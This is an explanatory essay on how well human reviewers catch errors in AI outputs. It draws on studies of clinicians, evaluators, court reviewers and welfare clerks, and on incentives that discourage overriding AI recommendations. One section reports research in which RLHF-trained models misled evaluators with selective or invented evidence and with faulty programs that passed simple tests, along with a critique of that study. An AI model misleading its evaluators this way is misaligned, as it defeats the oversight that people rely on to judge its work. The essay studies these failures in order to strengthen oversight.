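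The same users reject 39% of the plans Claude shows them but only 3% of individual permission requests. A plan arrives before the work has started, it concerns what the user is trying to achieve, and the user probably has an opinion about it. A single command gives them less to judge by. But users often reject a plan just to ask for a different approach, so the 39% doesn't measure how often they catch errors, and plans may need changing much more often than commands need blocking. Still, the gap is evidence against the idea that people will approve anything an AI system shows them.

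### Doctors and almost-right drafts

Biro and colleagues (2025) studied a task much closer to that of the letters office. They gave 20 primary care doctors 18 patient messages with AI-drafted replies, four of which contained serious errors, and asked them to edit the drafts before sending them. According to PcMED Project's summary, *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, the doctors missed about two thirds of the faulty drafts on average. At least 13 of the 20 missed each error, and only one doctor addressed all four.

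The errors weren't all subtle. Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* lists a misspelt medicine, outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccination, a reply that overlooked urgent signs of a blood clot, and one that treated a child's diabetic emergency as a stomach bug. It also reports that 35% to 45% of the doctors sent the faulty drafts unedited. Since at least 65% missed each error, at least a fifth must have edited each faulty draft but left the error in. An organisation that counts edits as proof of review would have recorded those drafts as carefully reviewed.

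The researchers suggest that the doctors may have become less vigilant because most of the drafts were sound. But the session had only 18 messages, and four faulty drafts is a high rate, so trust and anchoring seem at least as likely to explain the missed errors. In the survey afterwards, 90% of the doctors said they trusted the drafts. The study doesn't show how many would have missed the clot or the diabetic emergency if they had written the reply themselves.

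Doctors in real clinics treat AI drafts with more suspicion than those in Biro's simulation, or at least use fewer of them. *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses* (Hu, Guo and colleagues, 2025) reports that clinicians used 12% of drafts in one live pilot and 20% in another. In a third, they used 17.5% overall, rising to 35.8% in a follow-up, and used only 2.6% of drafts with little or no editing. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* (Guo, Hu and colleagues, 2026) also found low use and near-universal editing in real-world pilots. Biro's doctors had to deal with every draft, whereas these clinicians could ignore a poor one and write their own reply. The pilots therefore suggest that the simulation overstates how many faulty drafts reach patients. They are weaker evidence on whether clinicians catch the errors in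 the drafts they keep, because an edited draft can still be wrong.

Correcting a draft properly can also take more time than the draft saves. Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026) reports that physicians may spend longer editing AI replies than writing their own. The researchers compared AI drafts with real replies and analysed 146,000 conversations between patients and doctors. If they are right, a busy doctor saves time by discarding the draft or sending it nearly unchanged, and the careful editing the organisation relies on takes the longest.

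Training doesn't remove the problem either. In a randomised trial that NEJM Clinician summarises, 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course in AI literacy diagnosed six fictitious patients. They could consult ChatGPT, and about 70% did. One group received error-free suggestions, and the other received suggestions in which the researchers had planted serious errors. The second group scored significantly lower on diagnostic reasoning, so the course hadn't enabled the doctors to set the bad advice aside, though part of the gap may reflect the correct advice they didn't get.

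### Evaluators who were given reasons

If reviewers trust an AI's output too readily, a natural response is to have the AI explain itself so that they can see where it went wrong. *The Narrative AI Advantage* (Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, 2025) tested this at MIT Solve, which runs competitions for ventures with a social purpose. In the study, 228 evaluators, including 72 experts, decided which of 48 entries to a health competition should advance. Each was randomly assigned two of three conditions: no AI, a pass-or-fail recommendation from GPT-4, or the recommendation with a written rationale.

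Evaluators with AI help were 9 percentage points more likely to fail an entry than those without it. The AI's rationale made no significant difference on objective criteria, which an evaluator could settle from the facts of the entry. On subjective criteria, people followed the AI's recommendation 12 percentage points more often when it came with a rationale. Experts were no less susceptible than non-experts. According to the paper, GPT-4 generates its rationale in the same way as its recommendation, by producing text, so the rationale is a plausible justification and not a record of how the model reached its answer.

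Following advice more often would be fine if the advice were good enough, so a later paper on the same experiment, *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations* (Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, 2025), looked at the quality of the decisions. Evaluators with either kind of AI help did better than those without it, but the rationales brought no improvement over bare recommendations. Wright's *AI explanations may do more harm than good* (2026) reports that a still later version found that bare recommendations improved decisions, while recommendations with rationales did not. Evaluators who read the rationales wrongly turned down more entries and made fewer "productive overrides", cases where a person correctly rejects bad advice.

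The versions differ on whether AI advice with a rationale is better than no AI at all, but in all of them adding the rationale increased deference and didn't improve decisions. "Wrong" here means that an independent expert panel disagreed, which is a reasonable standard for early-stage ideas but a less firm one than a payment record. For the letters office, the experiment suggests that a rationale for a judgement, such as a fluent paragraph on why a claimant had no good reason for missing a deadline, is more worrying than a rationale for an amount.

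The researchers also tracked mouse movements. When the AI recommended failing an entry on objective grounds, evaluators who clicked more were more likely to overrule it, especially if they saw a rationale. Engagement may produce scrutiny, but people may also click more because they already doubt the recommendation.

### Recording a judgement first

The most direct remedy for anchoring is to have reviewers commit to an answer before they see the AI's. Buçinca and colleagues tested this in 2021 as one of several "cognitive forcing" designs, which make people think before they can accept advice. These designs reduced overreliance more than explanations did, but participants gave the worst ratings to the ones that worked best. Organisations that also measure reviewers' speed may soon drop a design that reviewers dislike.

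A trial with doctors had more mixed results. In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026) randomised 70 physicians to see an AI system's analysis either before or after giving their own. Those who saw the AI first scored 85% on average and those who answered first scored 82%, compared with 75% for physicians using conventional resources. The 3-point difference between the two orders wasn't statistically significant, but the trial was designed to detect a difference of 10 points. On the final diagnosis and next steps, which matter most in practice, physicians who saw the AI first scored significantly higher, by 8.9 points.

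The trial measured how often physicians were right, not how often they caught the AI's mistakes, so its result may not count against judging first. The AI alone scored 87%, so a physician who agreed with it every time would have done well. Seeing the AI's answer first helps the average score when the AI is better than the person, but the reviewer is there for the cases where the AI is wrong. When physicians who had answered first then saw the AI's analysis, their scores on diagnosis and next steps rose in 36% of cases and fell in 8%, and a review step exists largely to limit those declines.

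The order also affected the AI, which apparently anchored on the physician's answer when it came first. In a sample of cases, the AI's supposedly independent analysis included all three of the physician's initial diagnoses 48% of the time when the physician had answered first, compared with 3% when the AI had gone first. A reviewer may mistake the AI's repetition of their opinion for confirmation. An organisation that wants two separate judgements has to keep the reviewer's answer from the AI until the AI has produced its own. The letters office avoids this problem because the draft exists before any reviewer opens the case.

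Judging first added little time in the trial. Cases took 688 seconds on average instead of 631, and the difference wasn't significant. Among physicians who followed the instructions, the gap was 92 seconds. But physicians in both groups had to analyse each case themselves. Reviewers at the letters office now only read, so deciding every claim afresh would bring back much of the work the AI was supposed to save. A quicker version would have the reviewer open the file first and write down only the outcome and the amount. If that took three minutes per letter, 1,000 letters would need about seven reviewers for this step alone, and the office employs only five for everything.

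People also skip the step. Six of the 43 physicians who were supposed to answer first didn't always follow the procedure, and some pasted the patient's details into the AI without giving their own view. Software could enforce the order by hiding the draft until the reviewer has entered an answer, but a hurried reviewer could still enter a guess.

### Explanations and warnings

Explanations take time to read, and the evaluator experiment suggests that they can increase deference. In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, when the AI gave doctors a biased answer, their second diagnosis was often no better than their first, or worse. Showing them the model's reasoning before a third attempt didn't reduce the effect, though the study's estimates are far too imprecise to show how large the effect is. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* concludes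 more broadly that explanations don't consistently reduce automation bias and sometimes increase trust in wrong answers.

Reviewers can still benefit from seeing the evidence. A link to the page of the file that sets the amount lets a reviewer discover that 460 is wrong, whereas a paragraph arguing for 460 may simply persuade the reviewer to agree.

Warnings have better experimental support. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a randomised trial in which 72 AI-trained physicians worked through six cases with optional recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. Three of the recommendations contained deliberate, clinically significant errors. The treatment group also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, a number and a coloured traffic light showing how accurate the recommendation was likely to be. The number was the average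 of ratings from three other language models. This group scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the control group (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

The result is encouraging, but the trial tested the two parts of the warning together. The benchmark figure takes almost no effort to display, while the traffic light requires three more models to assess every case. The traffic light probably accounted for most of the benefit, since a physician can't use a general figure to identify which three of the six recommendations are wrong. But reviewers may also trust the light, so a green light on a faulty letter could make them more likely to miss the error than no light at all.

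Half of the recommendations in the trial were wrong, which makes a warning look more useful than it would be at the letters office. Suppose the office had a light that turned red for 80% of faulty letters and 10% of sound ones. On an ordinary day it would flag 24 of the 30 faulty letters and 97 of the 970 sound ones. About four in five red lights would be false alarms, and reviewers who noticed this might start to ignore them. If reviewers kept responding to the light, the office would benefit considerably, because it could spend most of its checking time on 121 letters instead of 1,000.

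### Breaks, rotation and a better task

Breaks and rotation are the obvious remedies for fatigue, but none of the experiments above tested them. If each office reviewer took a ten-minute break after every 50 letters, the three breaks would use 30 of their 420 minutes and reduce the time per letter from 2.1 minutes to 1.95. If a fault takes five minutes to find on average, as assumed earlier, the catch rate would fall from 34.3% to 32.3%. Rested reviewers would therefore need to catch just over two more faults in every hundred to make up for the lost time. That is a small improvement, but Anthropic's results suggest the benefit of breaks may be modest, because most of its testers approved the dangerous command even early in a session.

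Rotating reviewers between approving letters and other work would cost more, because the office would have to train more people. Each reviewer would also see fewer letters and might be slower to recognise an odd one. But reviewers who still decide some claims themselves keep the skill that approval depends on.

Neither remedy makes the task more interesting, which may be part of the problem. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025), specialists in psychology and computer science had 20 minutes to check an AI system's grading of 82 student answers, or about 15 seconds per answer. Many tried to check every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating. They preferred to look for something specific, such as points the AI had awarded unjustly, which they tried to find by working out its strengths and weaknesses. They also liked concentrating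 on borderline cases. The workshops recorded participants' experience and didn't measure whether any approach caught more errors.

Reviewers should find errors more easily when they know what to look for, and seeding the queue with deliberate errors would also make errors less rare. But reviewers who look for wrong amounts because the drafting chain often gets amounts wrong will be less likely to notice the first letter that invents a ground for refusal. The office would have to update the list of errors to look for whenever the system changed, and would still need some reviewers to read without a list.

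## What a reviewer can check an output against

An alert reviewer with plenty of time still needs something to compare the draft with. If a letter grants 460 a month, the reviewer can check that figure against the payment record. But the same letter may state that the claimant's back injury leaves her fit for office work, rely on a forecast that she will recover by spring, and express regret in a way that some readers would find cold. The reviewer can't check any of these against the file.

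### Four kinds of ground truth

Outputs differ in what could show them to be wrong at the moment of approval, and this limits what an approval can mean.

| What could settle the matter | Examples | What a reviewer can establish | What approval then means |
|---|---|---|---|
| A source that already exists | An amount, a date, a citation | Whether the output matches the source | The output is right, if the source is |
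| Redoing the work | A diagnosis, a legal analysis | Whether they reach the same answer themselves | Two people or systems agree |
| An outcome known only later | Whether a borrower will default | Whether the inputs are right and the estimate is reasonable | The risk seemed acceptable on what was known |
| Nothing that people agree on | The tone of a letter, a contested moderation decision | Whether the output follows the written policy | Someone with authority accepts the choice |

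A doctor who reads an AI-written diagnosis without looking at the test results can judge only whether it is plausible. Language models write fluently whether or not they are right, so plausibility is weak evidence that the diagnosis is correct, and the doctor's approval shouldn't count as a second opinion.

A sound forecast can still turn out wrong. If a lender correctly estimates an applicant's risk of default at 5%, about one in twenty such loans will default, even though the reviewer made no mistake in approving them. Only the results of many loans show whether the estimates are accurate. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, note that research on automation bias has mostly dealt with tasks where a person could in principle know the answer. Studies of forecasting more often describe algorithm aversion, where people stop following a system after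 seeing it make mistakes, even if it is more accurate than they are. Reviewers may therefore reject too many forecasts.

When people disagree about the right answer, such as whether a post is satire or abuse, a second reviewer who decides differently hasn't found an error. But frequent disagreement suggests that the policy leaves too much to reviewers' judgment.

Reviewers can disagree even about facts on paper. For *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026), Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues asked trained law students to apply written guidelines to 188 debt-collection cases from Los Angeles. The students agreed with each other 92% of the time on whether the evidence supported the stated balance of the debt. But nearly all the cases met this requirement, so people would often agree by chance. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance on a scale where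 1 is perfect, was only 0.50. This implies that the students' agreement was halfway between the roughly 84% expected by chance and 100%. The researchers took the majority view of three students as the correct answer. An organisation that measures its reviewers against answers chosen this way will count some reasonable disagreements as errors.

### Errors that leave nothing on the page

A false statement at least gives the reviewer something to question. *For the record* (O'Kane, Stonehouse-Smith and colleagues, 2026), a review of AI tools that write clinical notes, describes a transcription system that changed an instruction to wear an orthodontic facemask for at least 16 hours a day to at least ten minutes. An orthodontist would probably question that line. If the system had dropped the instruction, the note would still have read well, and the orthodontist would have had to remember the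 instruction to notice it was missing.

The review reports that AI tools invented 1.47% of the sentences in their notes and left out 3.45% of the sentences in the transcripts. Assessors judged 44% of the inventions and 16.7% of the omissions serious enough to change a patient's diagnosis or treatment. Serious inventions therefore made up about 0.65% of note sentences, and serious omissions about 0.58% of transcript sentences. These two rates aren't directly comparable because they have different bases. Still, serious omissions are common enough to matter, and simulation studies suggest that reviewers find omissions particularly hard to spot.

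In direct comparisons, clinicians were more likely than AI to omit information, but AI was more likely to invent it. A summary has to omit most of what was said, and deciding what matters takes judgement. When several AI tools wrote up the same consultation, only 35.8% of their statements were consistent.

O'Kane and colleagues also report that review cut clinically significant errors in notes made by speech recognition from 63.6% to 7.8%. A clinician who checks such a note has usually heard the conversation, but the letters office's reviewers have never met the claimant. If the drafting chain's summary leaves out a hospital letter that explains a missed deadline, the refusal will look reasonable to a reviewer who works from that summary.

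Automated approvers also have trouble with omissions. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers, some by changing text and others by deleting it. The best AI system caught 71 and the worst caught 30. The seven errors that every system missed were all omissions. One was a deleted statement that the researchers had reported all their measures and exclusions.

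This experiment tested only AI models, so it doesn't show that human reviewers would miss the same seven. Litvak doesn't report how many of the 100 errors were deletions, so the miss rate for deletions can't be calculated. Another AI model scored the results, and a person only spot-checked the scoring. But the result fits earlier work that Litvak cites, in which models did badly at identifying deleted passages even when they had both versions of a document.

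A list of what the output must contain helps a reviewer notice some omissions. If every refusal letter has to state the deadline for an appeal, a reviewer with a list will notice when the deadline is missing. But no list would include evidence specific to one case, such as a claimant's letter from a hospital. To notice that a refusal letter leaves out such evidence, the reviewer has to read the file first and decide what the refusal ought to mention before reading it.

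### The case that didn't exist

Legal citations should be among the easiest things to check, because a lawyer can search a database and find out within minutes whether a case exists. Yet on 9 April 2026 Sullivan & Cromwell, a prestigious Wall Street law firm, filed an emergency motion in the bankruptcy of Prince Global Holdings that cited a nonexistent case, misquoted the Bankruptcy Code and misdescribed other authorities. According to Legal Cheek (2026), opposing lawyers at Boies Schiller Flexner pointed out the errors to the court.

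Nine days after the filing, a senior partner at Sullivan & Cromwell apologised to the judge in a letter that attributed some of the errors to AI "hallucinations" and attached a schedule of the mistakes. The firm rechecked its other filings in the matter and found no more errors that it believed came from AI, as Law360's *Sullivan & Cromwell Alerts SDNY To AI Errors In Ch. 15 Case* (2026) reports. Bloomberg Law's *Sullivan & Cromwell Apologizes to Judge for AI Hallucinations* (2026) adds that the firm hadn't properly reviewed the citations or followed its own protocols. The urgency of the motion may have contributed, but the firm had skilled lawyers, a rule and a source to check the citations against. A search for each case name would have exposed the invented one.

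The other errors take more work to find. To catch a misquotation, a lawyer has to compare the quoted words with the source. Catching a misdescribed authority requires reading the decision and judging whether it supports the argument, which is close to redoing the analysis. Checking only that every citation exists would have caught just the most embarrassing kind of error in the motion.

A test of AI reviewers suggests how much opening the source can help. In *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026) planted errors in recent scientific papers, including misreported findings from cited works. In astrophysics, the one system that always had to retrieve the cited papers caught 46.7% of the citation errors, and no other system caught more than 26.7%. It had no such lead in machine learning, apparently because the other models already had better knowledge of that literature.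 Even in astrophysics, it missed more than half of the citation errors despite having access to the cited papers.

Sullivan & Cromwell's opponents had a strong motive to look up its citations. Many people affected by a bad output have no one to check it for them. In Los Angeles, defendants respond in only 6% of debt-collection cases. When a defendant doesn't respond, the court can issue a default judgment, which lets the creditor win unopposed. Court attorneys have about four minutes to check more than a dozen legal requirements against a file that averages 55 pages. Worledge and colleagues found that 4% of the 188 judgments they audited should never have been granted and another 10% should have been for less money. In a random sample of 92 requests, the court had rejected none, although six had defects serious enough to rule out a judgment.

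### Refusals that nobody sees tested

Reviewers often see the outcomes of only some of their decisions, which can limit how much they learn from experience. A refused loan applicant never gets the chance to repay or default, so the lender can't find out whether the refusal was right.

Suppose two lenders each receive 1,000 applications, refuse 200 and see 40 of their 800 loans default. At one lender, 180 of the refused applicants would have repaid, and at the other only 100 would have, but the lenders' records are identical. Reviewers at both will remember the 40 bad loans and may become stricter, but they won't be able to tell from experience when they have become too strict. Likewise, when a reviewer overrides the AI's recommendation to approve a loan, nobody learns which of them was right.

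A child-protection hotline faces a similar gap. In Allegheny County, which De-Arteaga and colleagues studied, staff sent about 45% of calls for investigation, and a social worker visited only those families. For the rest, the county could learn something from another call about the same child, but the lack of one could mean either that the child was safe or that nobody reported a problem.

At the letters office the feedback is skewed in the opposite direction, because a claimant who is wrongly refused may appeal, but one who is paid too much will rarely complain. If the office judged its reviewers by complaints, it would learn almost nothing about overpayments, and reviewers could avoid complaints by being generous.

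A lender can fill part of the gap by approving a small random share of the applicants it would otherwise refuse and seeing how many repay. The lender loses money on those who default, and the same method at a hotline would send investigators to families that staff had decided to leave alone. The letters office can check its work more easily because most of its facts are already on file. Someone can recheck a random sample of letters, including those nobody complained about.

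### Call screeners who could see for themselves

A technical fault in Allegheny County showed that reviewers can resist wrong recommendations. In August 2016 the county began giving its hotline staff a risk score from 1 to 20 for each call, calculated from government records about the family. Some inputs were wrong, so staff sometimes saw the wrong score. De-Arteaga and colleagues recalculated the scores and compared them with the staff's decisions. Their data covered 11,802 cases from before and after the county introduced the score, excluding calls where staff had no choice.

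When the tool showed a score between 11 and 15, staff sent almost 60% of the cases that should have scored higher for investigation, compared with about 30% of the others. The investigations suggest that staff were right, because social workers accepted more than half of the underrated cases for services, but only 15% of the other investigated cases in that range. Staff decisions had moved closer to the tool's scores since the county introduced it, so staff weren't simply ignoring it.

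Staff were less good at spotting scores that were too high. The highest scores made an investigation "mandatory" unless a supervisor agreed to drop it. Staff sent 66% of all cases with this label for investigation, and 57% of those that shouldn't have had it.

The researchers think access to other information was a key reason the staff succeeded. Staff had heard the call and could open the county's records, which still held the correct data while the score was using wrong inputs. They also had experience screening calls without a score. The researchers didn't vary these conditions, so the study can't show how much each contributed. Also, the "correct" score was only what the model would have given with the right inputs, and many of the errors were small.

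The county's tool showed only a number. De-Arteaga and colleagues suspect that if it had shown more of the underlying data, staff might have trusted that display and stopped looking at the originals. An AI-written case summary shows much more than a number, so reviewers at the letters office may need stronger encouragement to open the file than the hotline staff did.

### Quotations, critiques and debates

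Worledge and colleagues also tested an AI assistant for the Los Angeles court. For each legal requirement, it recommends a finding and shows the passages it relied on, highlighted in the original documents. Before the assistant writes its explanation, the software looks for each quotation in the case file and discards any it can't locate. This guards against invented quotations, though the assistant can still choose the wrong passage or overlook the one that matters.

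The researchers randomly gave the assistant to some of the 66 law students in a simulated review. Students who had it judged the requirements correctly 5.3 percentage points more often and worked 26% faster. The gains were clearest where checking meant searching many pages for a particular fact, such as the date of the last payment. The results were less certain for the chain of ownership of a debt, which takes more reasoning to check.

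The assistant had a smaller effect on the catch rate than one might infer from these figures. In the results for each requirement, students without the assistant caught 67 of 89 defects and students with it caught 75. Six of the eight extra catches were on one requirement, that the creditor not ask for more than it had in its original complaint. On the other requirements, the assistant mainly stopped students from rejecting sound paperwork, which is useful to a court but doesn't protect many more defendants.

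Students with the assistant caught most of its mistakes but accepted some where unaided students got the answer right. No group saw the recommendations without the quotations, so the trial can't show how much the quotations helped. The assistant alone was more accurate than unaided students on every requirement, so students could have improved their accuracy just by following it. The students had up to ten minutes per case and an explicit checklist, which the court's own attorneys don't have.

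Quotations are less useful when no single passage settles the question. Another model can then write a critique that points to a suspected flaw, so the reviewer can examine one claim instead of a whole document. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) cites Saunders et al. (2022) and McAleese et al. (2024) as evidence that critiques help people find flaws in summaries and AI-written code. But critic models also invent problems, and a reviewer who can't judge the work may not be able to judge the criticism either.

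Reviewers can also read the best case for each possible answer. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, recruited 192 people to answer questions that were hard without specialist knowledge. GPT-4 was right on 75% of the questions, and participants knew that it was usually but not always correct. Those who read its arguments for both answers before discussing the question with it did better than the others when GPT-4 was wrong, but not overall. The method may still suit review, which is meant to catch wrong answers, as long as reviewers don't start rejecting too many right ones.

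In their second experiment, participants checked GPT-4's answers through online research, and some also had guidance from GPT-4 on how to check them. Both groups became more confident in the answers, including the wrong ones. The researchers also reanalysed an earlier, more encouraging experiment and found that its participants had probably done well partly because they had knowledge the model lacked. The hotline staff had a similar advantage. Reviewers will lose this advantage as models gain knowledge, unless they can see information that the model hasn't used.

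In a debate, two AIs argue for opposite answers before a judge. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, had Claude Opus 4.5 debate little-known developments in science and technology before non-expert judges. They led about half of the judges to start with a mistaken belief about the topic. After reading a debate, judges chose the right answer 57.6% of the time, up from 41.3%. When a single AI adviser argued for one answer, accuracy barely changed, from 51.3% to 48.8%.

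The comparison matters because an AI draft with a written rationale resembles the single adviser. But a drafting chain is usually right, whereas the adviser argued for the wrong answer half the time. The judges were choosing between two answers, so guessing would have raised their accuracy from 41.3% to 50%. A weighted vote among several judges reached 65.3%, still far too low for approving benefit letters. Among weaker AI judges, debate made GPT-5.2 more accurate and may have made Claude Sonnet 4 less accurate.

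### Training on approvals

Training an AI system on its reviewers' decisions assumes that approval tracks quality, which Mitchell and colleagues questioned. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) studied what happens when approval does not track quality. RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, trains a model to produce outputs that people rate highly, usually with a second model that imitates their ratings. Wen and colleagues gave evaluators three minutes to judge an answer about a long story, or ten minutes to judge a computer program.

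Evaluators approved more outputs from the models after training, but the outputs were hardly more often correct. In one version of the reading task, the share of wrong answers that evaluators accepted rose from 41.0% to 65.1%. For programs, it rose by 18.3 percentage points. The trained models gave selective or invented evidence for wrong answers, and wrote faulty programs that passed the simple tests evaluators tended to run.

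However, the experiment had serious faults. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined its code in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* and found that training had cut the stories so short that 86% to 88% of examples lacked the information needed to answer the question. The model that assigned the rewards was never given the stories. The system therefore had little chance of learning to answer correctly, though it could still learn to sound right. When the researchers fixed these faults and used a newer model, training raised accuracy from 49% to 72%, and the misleading pattern disappeared. With the newer model and the faults put back, accuracy stayed close to chance, although it didn't fall as it had in the original experiment.

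Chandna and colleagues retested only one of the three set-ups and didn't repeat the human evaluations, so they haven't disproved the whole result. They also accept that training on human approval can give a model an incentive to mislead. But the original percentages are a poor guide to what ordinary training does.

The letters office could accidentally reproduce the same faults if it tuned its drafting chain on approvals from reviewers who never opened the file. It would then be rewarding letters for sounding right, much as the experiment did. It would do better to train on a smaller set of letters that someone had checked against the file.

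## The reviewer's power to refuse, and what the law requires

A reviewer at the letters office may have enough time, open the file and see that the claimant is due 640 a month, not 460. She may still approve the letter, because sending it back could be worse for her than approving it.

### What a refusal costs the reviewer

A reviewer can approve a letter with one click but often has to explain a refusal. *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2021) cites public agencies that require a written justification and a supervisor's approval for every override. This requirement has a sensible purpose, because people often override good advice. The paper cites evidence that judges in several American jurisdictions frequently overrode recommendations to release defendants, which inflated detention rates. But requiring a reason only for refusals makes refusing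 slower than approving.

Suppose that at the letters office, the reason and the sign-off take 10 minutes for each rejected letter. A reviewer who caught all six faulty letters in her daily 200 would spend an hour on paperwork, leaving her 1.8 minutes for each letter instead of 2.1. A colleague who approved every letter without reading it would meet the daily target by mid-morning.

Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2016 to 2019, compared tax records with the income that welfare recipients had reported, and a mismatch often led to a debt notice. The European Data Protection Supervisor's *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) describes how staff who were formally responsible for validating the notices often processed them without proper review, under targets that rewarded volume over accuracy. The staff could in theory have overridden the system, but their managers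 didn't reward them for protecting claimants.

A reviewer also risks more blame for refusing a sound letter than for approving a faulty one. She alone is blamed for a wrong refusal, whereas an error she approves may never be discovered, and if it is, part of the blame falls on the system. The EDPS notes that operators may hesitate to override a system because they fear the consequences if it turns out to be right.

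A simple model shows how much this can matter. Let $a$ be the chance that someone traces an escape back to the reviewer, and $b$ the chance that a supervisor faults her for refusing a sound letter. If both kinds of blame hurt equally and she cares only about avoiding them, she will refuse a letter only when she thinks the probability that it is faulty is above

$$\frac{b}{a+b}$$

With $a$ at 10% and $b$ at 50%, the reviewer has to be 83% sure that a letter is wrong before she will send it back. If repairing a letter takes 10 minutes and an escape loses 600, as assumed earlier, sending a letter back is worthwhile whenever the chance of a fault is above 1.7%. So a reviewer who is half sure that a letter is wrong will approve it, even though everyone else would be better off if she sent it back.

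These chances are invented, and most reviewers care about more than blame. But the model also shows that treating both mistakes alike isn't enough. If $b$ fell to 10%, the reviewer would still refuse only when a fault was more likely than not. Lowering her threshold to 1.7% would require a $b$ of about 1 in 600, which in practice means never blaming anyone for an honest refusal.

### Poland's three profiles

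Polish job centres faced several of these pressures at once. In 2014 the government began sorting unemployed people into three profiles, which determined what help they could apply for. According to AlgorithmWatch's *Poland*, the system used 24 pieces of data. Eight, including age, gender and disability, came from registration. The rest came from an interview in which the clerk matched each reply to a preset answer. The question about the main obstacle to finding work had 22 possible answers.

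About two thirds of people went into the second profile, which received the most resources. The third profile held around 30%, including people with chronic illness, disability or addiction, and in practice job centres offered this group little. Someone placed in the wrong profile could therefore lose most of their support.

Clerks could accept or refuse the computer's result, but early statistics suggested that they changed just under 1 in 100. This was mainly because they lacked time to consider cases in detail, though they also feared repercussions from supervisors if someone later questioned a decision. According to the EDPS, some local managers discouraged or prohibited overrides because they feared scrutiny from above. HIIG, a Berlin institute for internet research, adds that the rules made it difficult to change a person's category.

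Clerks probably didn't leave 99% of results alone simply because they agreed with them. A system that was right 99% of the time would produce the same override rate, but in the government's own evaluation, 44% of job centres called profiling useless in their daily work and 80% wanted the system changed. These are opinions about the scheme, so they don't show how many individual results were wrong.

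The ministry had also given its clerks conflicting aims. It presented the profile as advice and left the final say to staff, but it wanted job centres to decide more uniformly, and every override made them less uniform. Practice varied with local culture. In many areas the computer's profile effectively determined the outcome, while in others it was one part of a wider assessment. Automation bias is therefore at most part of the explanation. *How Context Matters*, a mixed-methods study of the Polish scheme, finds that policy, organisation, professional norms and technology all shape how front-line staff oversee such a system.

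Unemployed people had no right to learn how the system had classified them, to challenge the result or to demand that a person reconsider it. *Changing social citizenship through information technology* reports that the ministry also advised counsellors to conceal the questionnaire and its answer choices to guard against abuse.

Pressure from outsiders eventually ended the scheme. The Panoptykon Foundation, a digital rights group, used freedom of information law to obtain the questions and scoring rules. State auditors found the profiling ineffective and potentially discriminatory. The human rights commissioner took it to the Constitutional Court, which ruled it unconstitutional in 2018, mainly because parliament, not the government, should have decided what data the scheme used. The government then moved to abolish it by December 2019, more than five years after the reform and too late for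 most of the people it had misclassified.

### Where the blame lands

When something goes wrong, the person who approved the output is the easiest one to find. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) examines high-profile accidents involving automated systems and the news coverage of them. Elish uses "moral crumple zone" to describe a person who takes the blame without having had real control. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver, whereas a moral crumple zone protects the technological system at the operator's expense, according to a summary of her work by EPIC, a group that promotes ethnography.

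Green describes a case in Detroit, where police arrested a Black man because of a clearly wrong facial recognition match. Representatives of the three companies behind the system blamed its users. The police chief blamed "sloppy" investigative work, and the department disciplined the detective and a commanding officer. Yet the chief had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time, and he and the vendors, not the detective, had put it into use.

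The person in the crumple zone can be partly at fault. Green accepts that the Detroit officers could have investigated properly. In 2018 an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona while its safety driver was watching a television show on her phone. American investigators found that her distraction had kept her from acting in time, but they also faulted Uber for a design that did too little to make sure she was watching. Such cases are crumple zones because people focus on the operator and overlook those who could prevent the next accident.

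At the letters office, blaming a reviewer for an escape raises $a$ in the model, but it would encourage care only for faults she had a fair chance of catching. If she has 2.1 minutes per letter and catches a third of the faults, most escapes will reflect her workload. Punishing her for them teaches her that approving is dangerous and refusing is slow, but gives her no way to do either better.

### Green's case against oversight rules

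Green objects more broadly that rules requiring human review can leave people less protected than they would be without such rules. He surveyed 41 laws, guidelines and other documents on government algorithms. Twenty restrict "solely" automated decisions, 14 emphasise that staff keep their discretion, and seven call for "meaningful" human involvement.

He argues that none of these approaches has good evidence behind it. A ban on solely automated decisions encourages agencies to add a person who merely approves the output. Discretion helps only if people know when to use it, and most studies suggest that they don't. Police in London, for example, judged a facial recognition system's matches correct three times as often as they were. Policies that require meaningful involvement don't define it, and the explanations they recommend can increase trust in wrong advice.

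Even if reviewers can't catch the errors, the rules can let an agency adopt a system that nobody would accept on its own, because a person will supposedly check it. Austria's employment service praised its algorithm as objective and precise, but called it a mere "second opinion" when people raised concerns. The agency takes the credit when such a system does well and can blame the clerk when it fails. Green thinks shifting blame this way would do harm even if reviewers were reliable, because leaders would still be less accountable for what they chose to deploy.

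Green finds the same reasoning in *State v. Loomis*, a Wisconsin case about COMPAS, a tool that predicts whether a defendant will be arrested again. The state's supreme court allowed judges to consult it in sentencing as long as they kept their discretion. It then upheld Loomis's sentence partly because the trial judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green points out that a tool has no purpose if it is never allowed to change a sentence. If it does change sentences, it has to be good enough to do so, and the judge's discretion doesn't establish that it is.

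He proposes instead that agencies justify a system in writing, with evidence that it is suitable and that the proposed review works. They could use the system only after the public had reviewed and approved the justification. If an agency expects to need many overrides, it should fix the system or abandon it.

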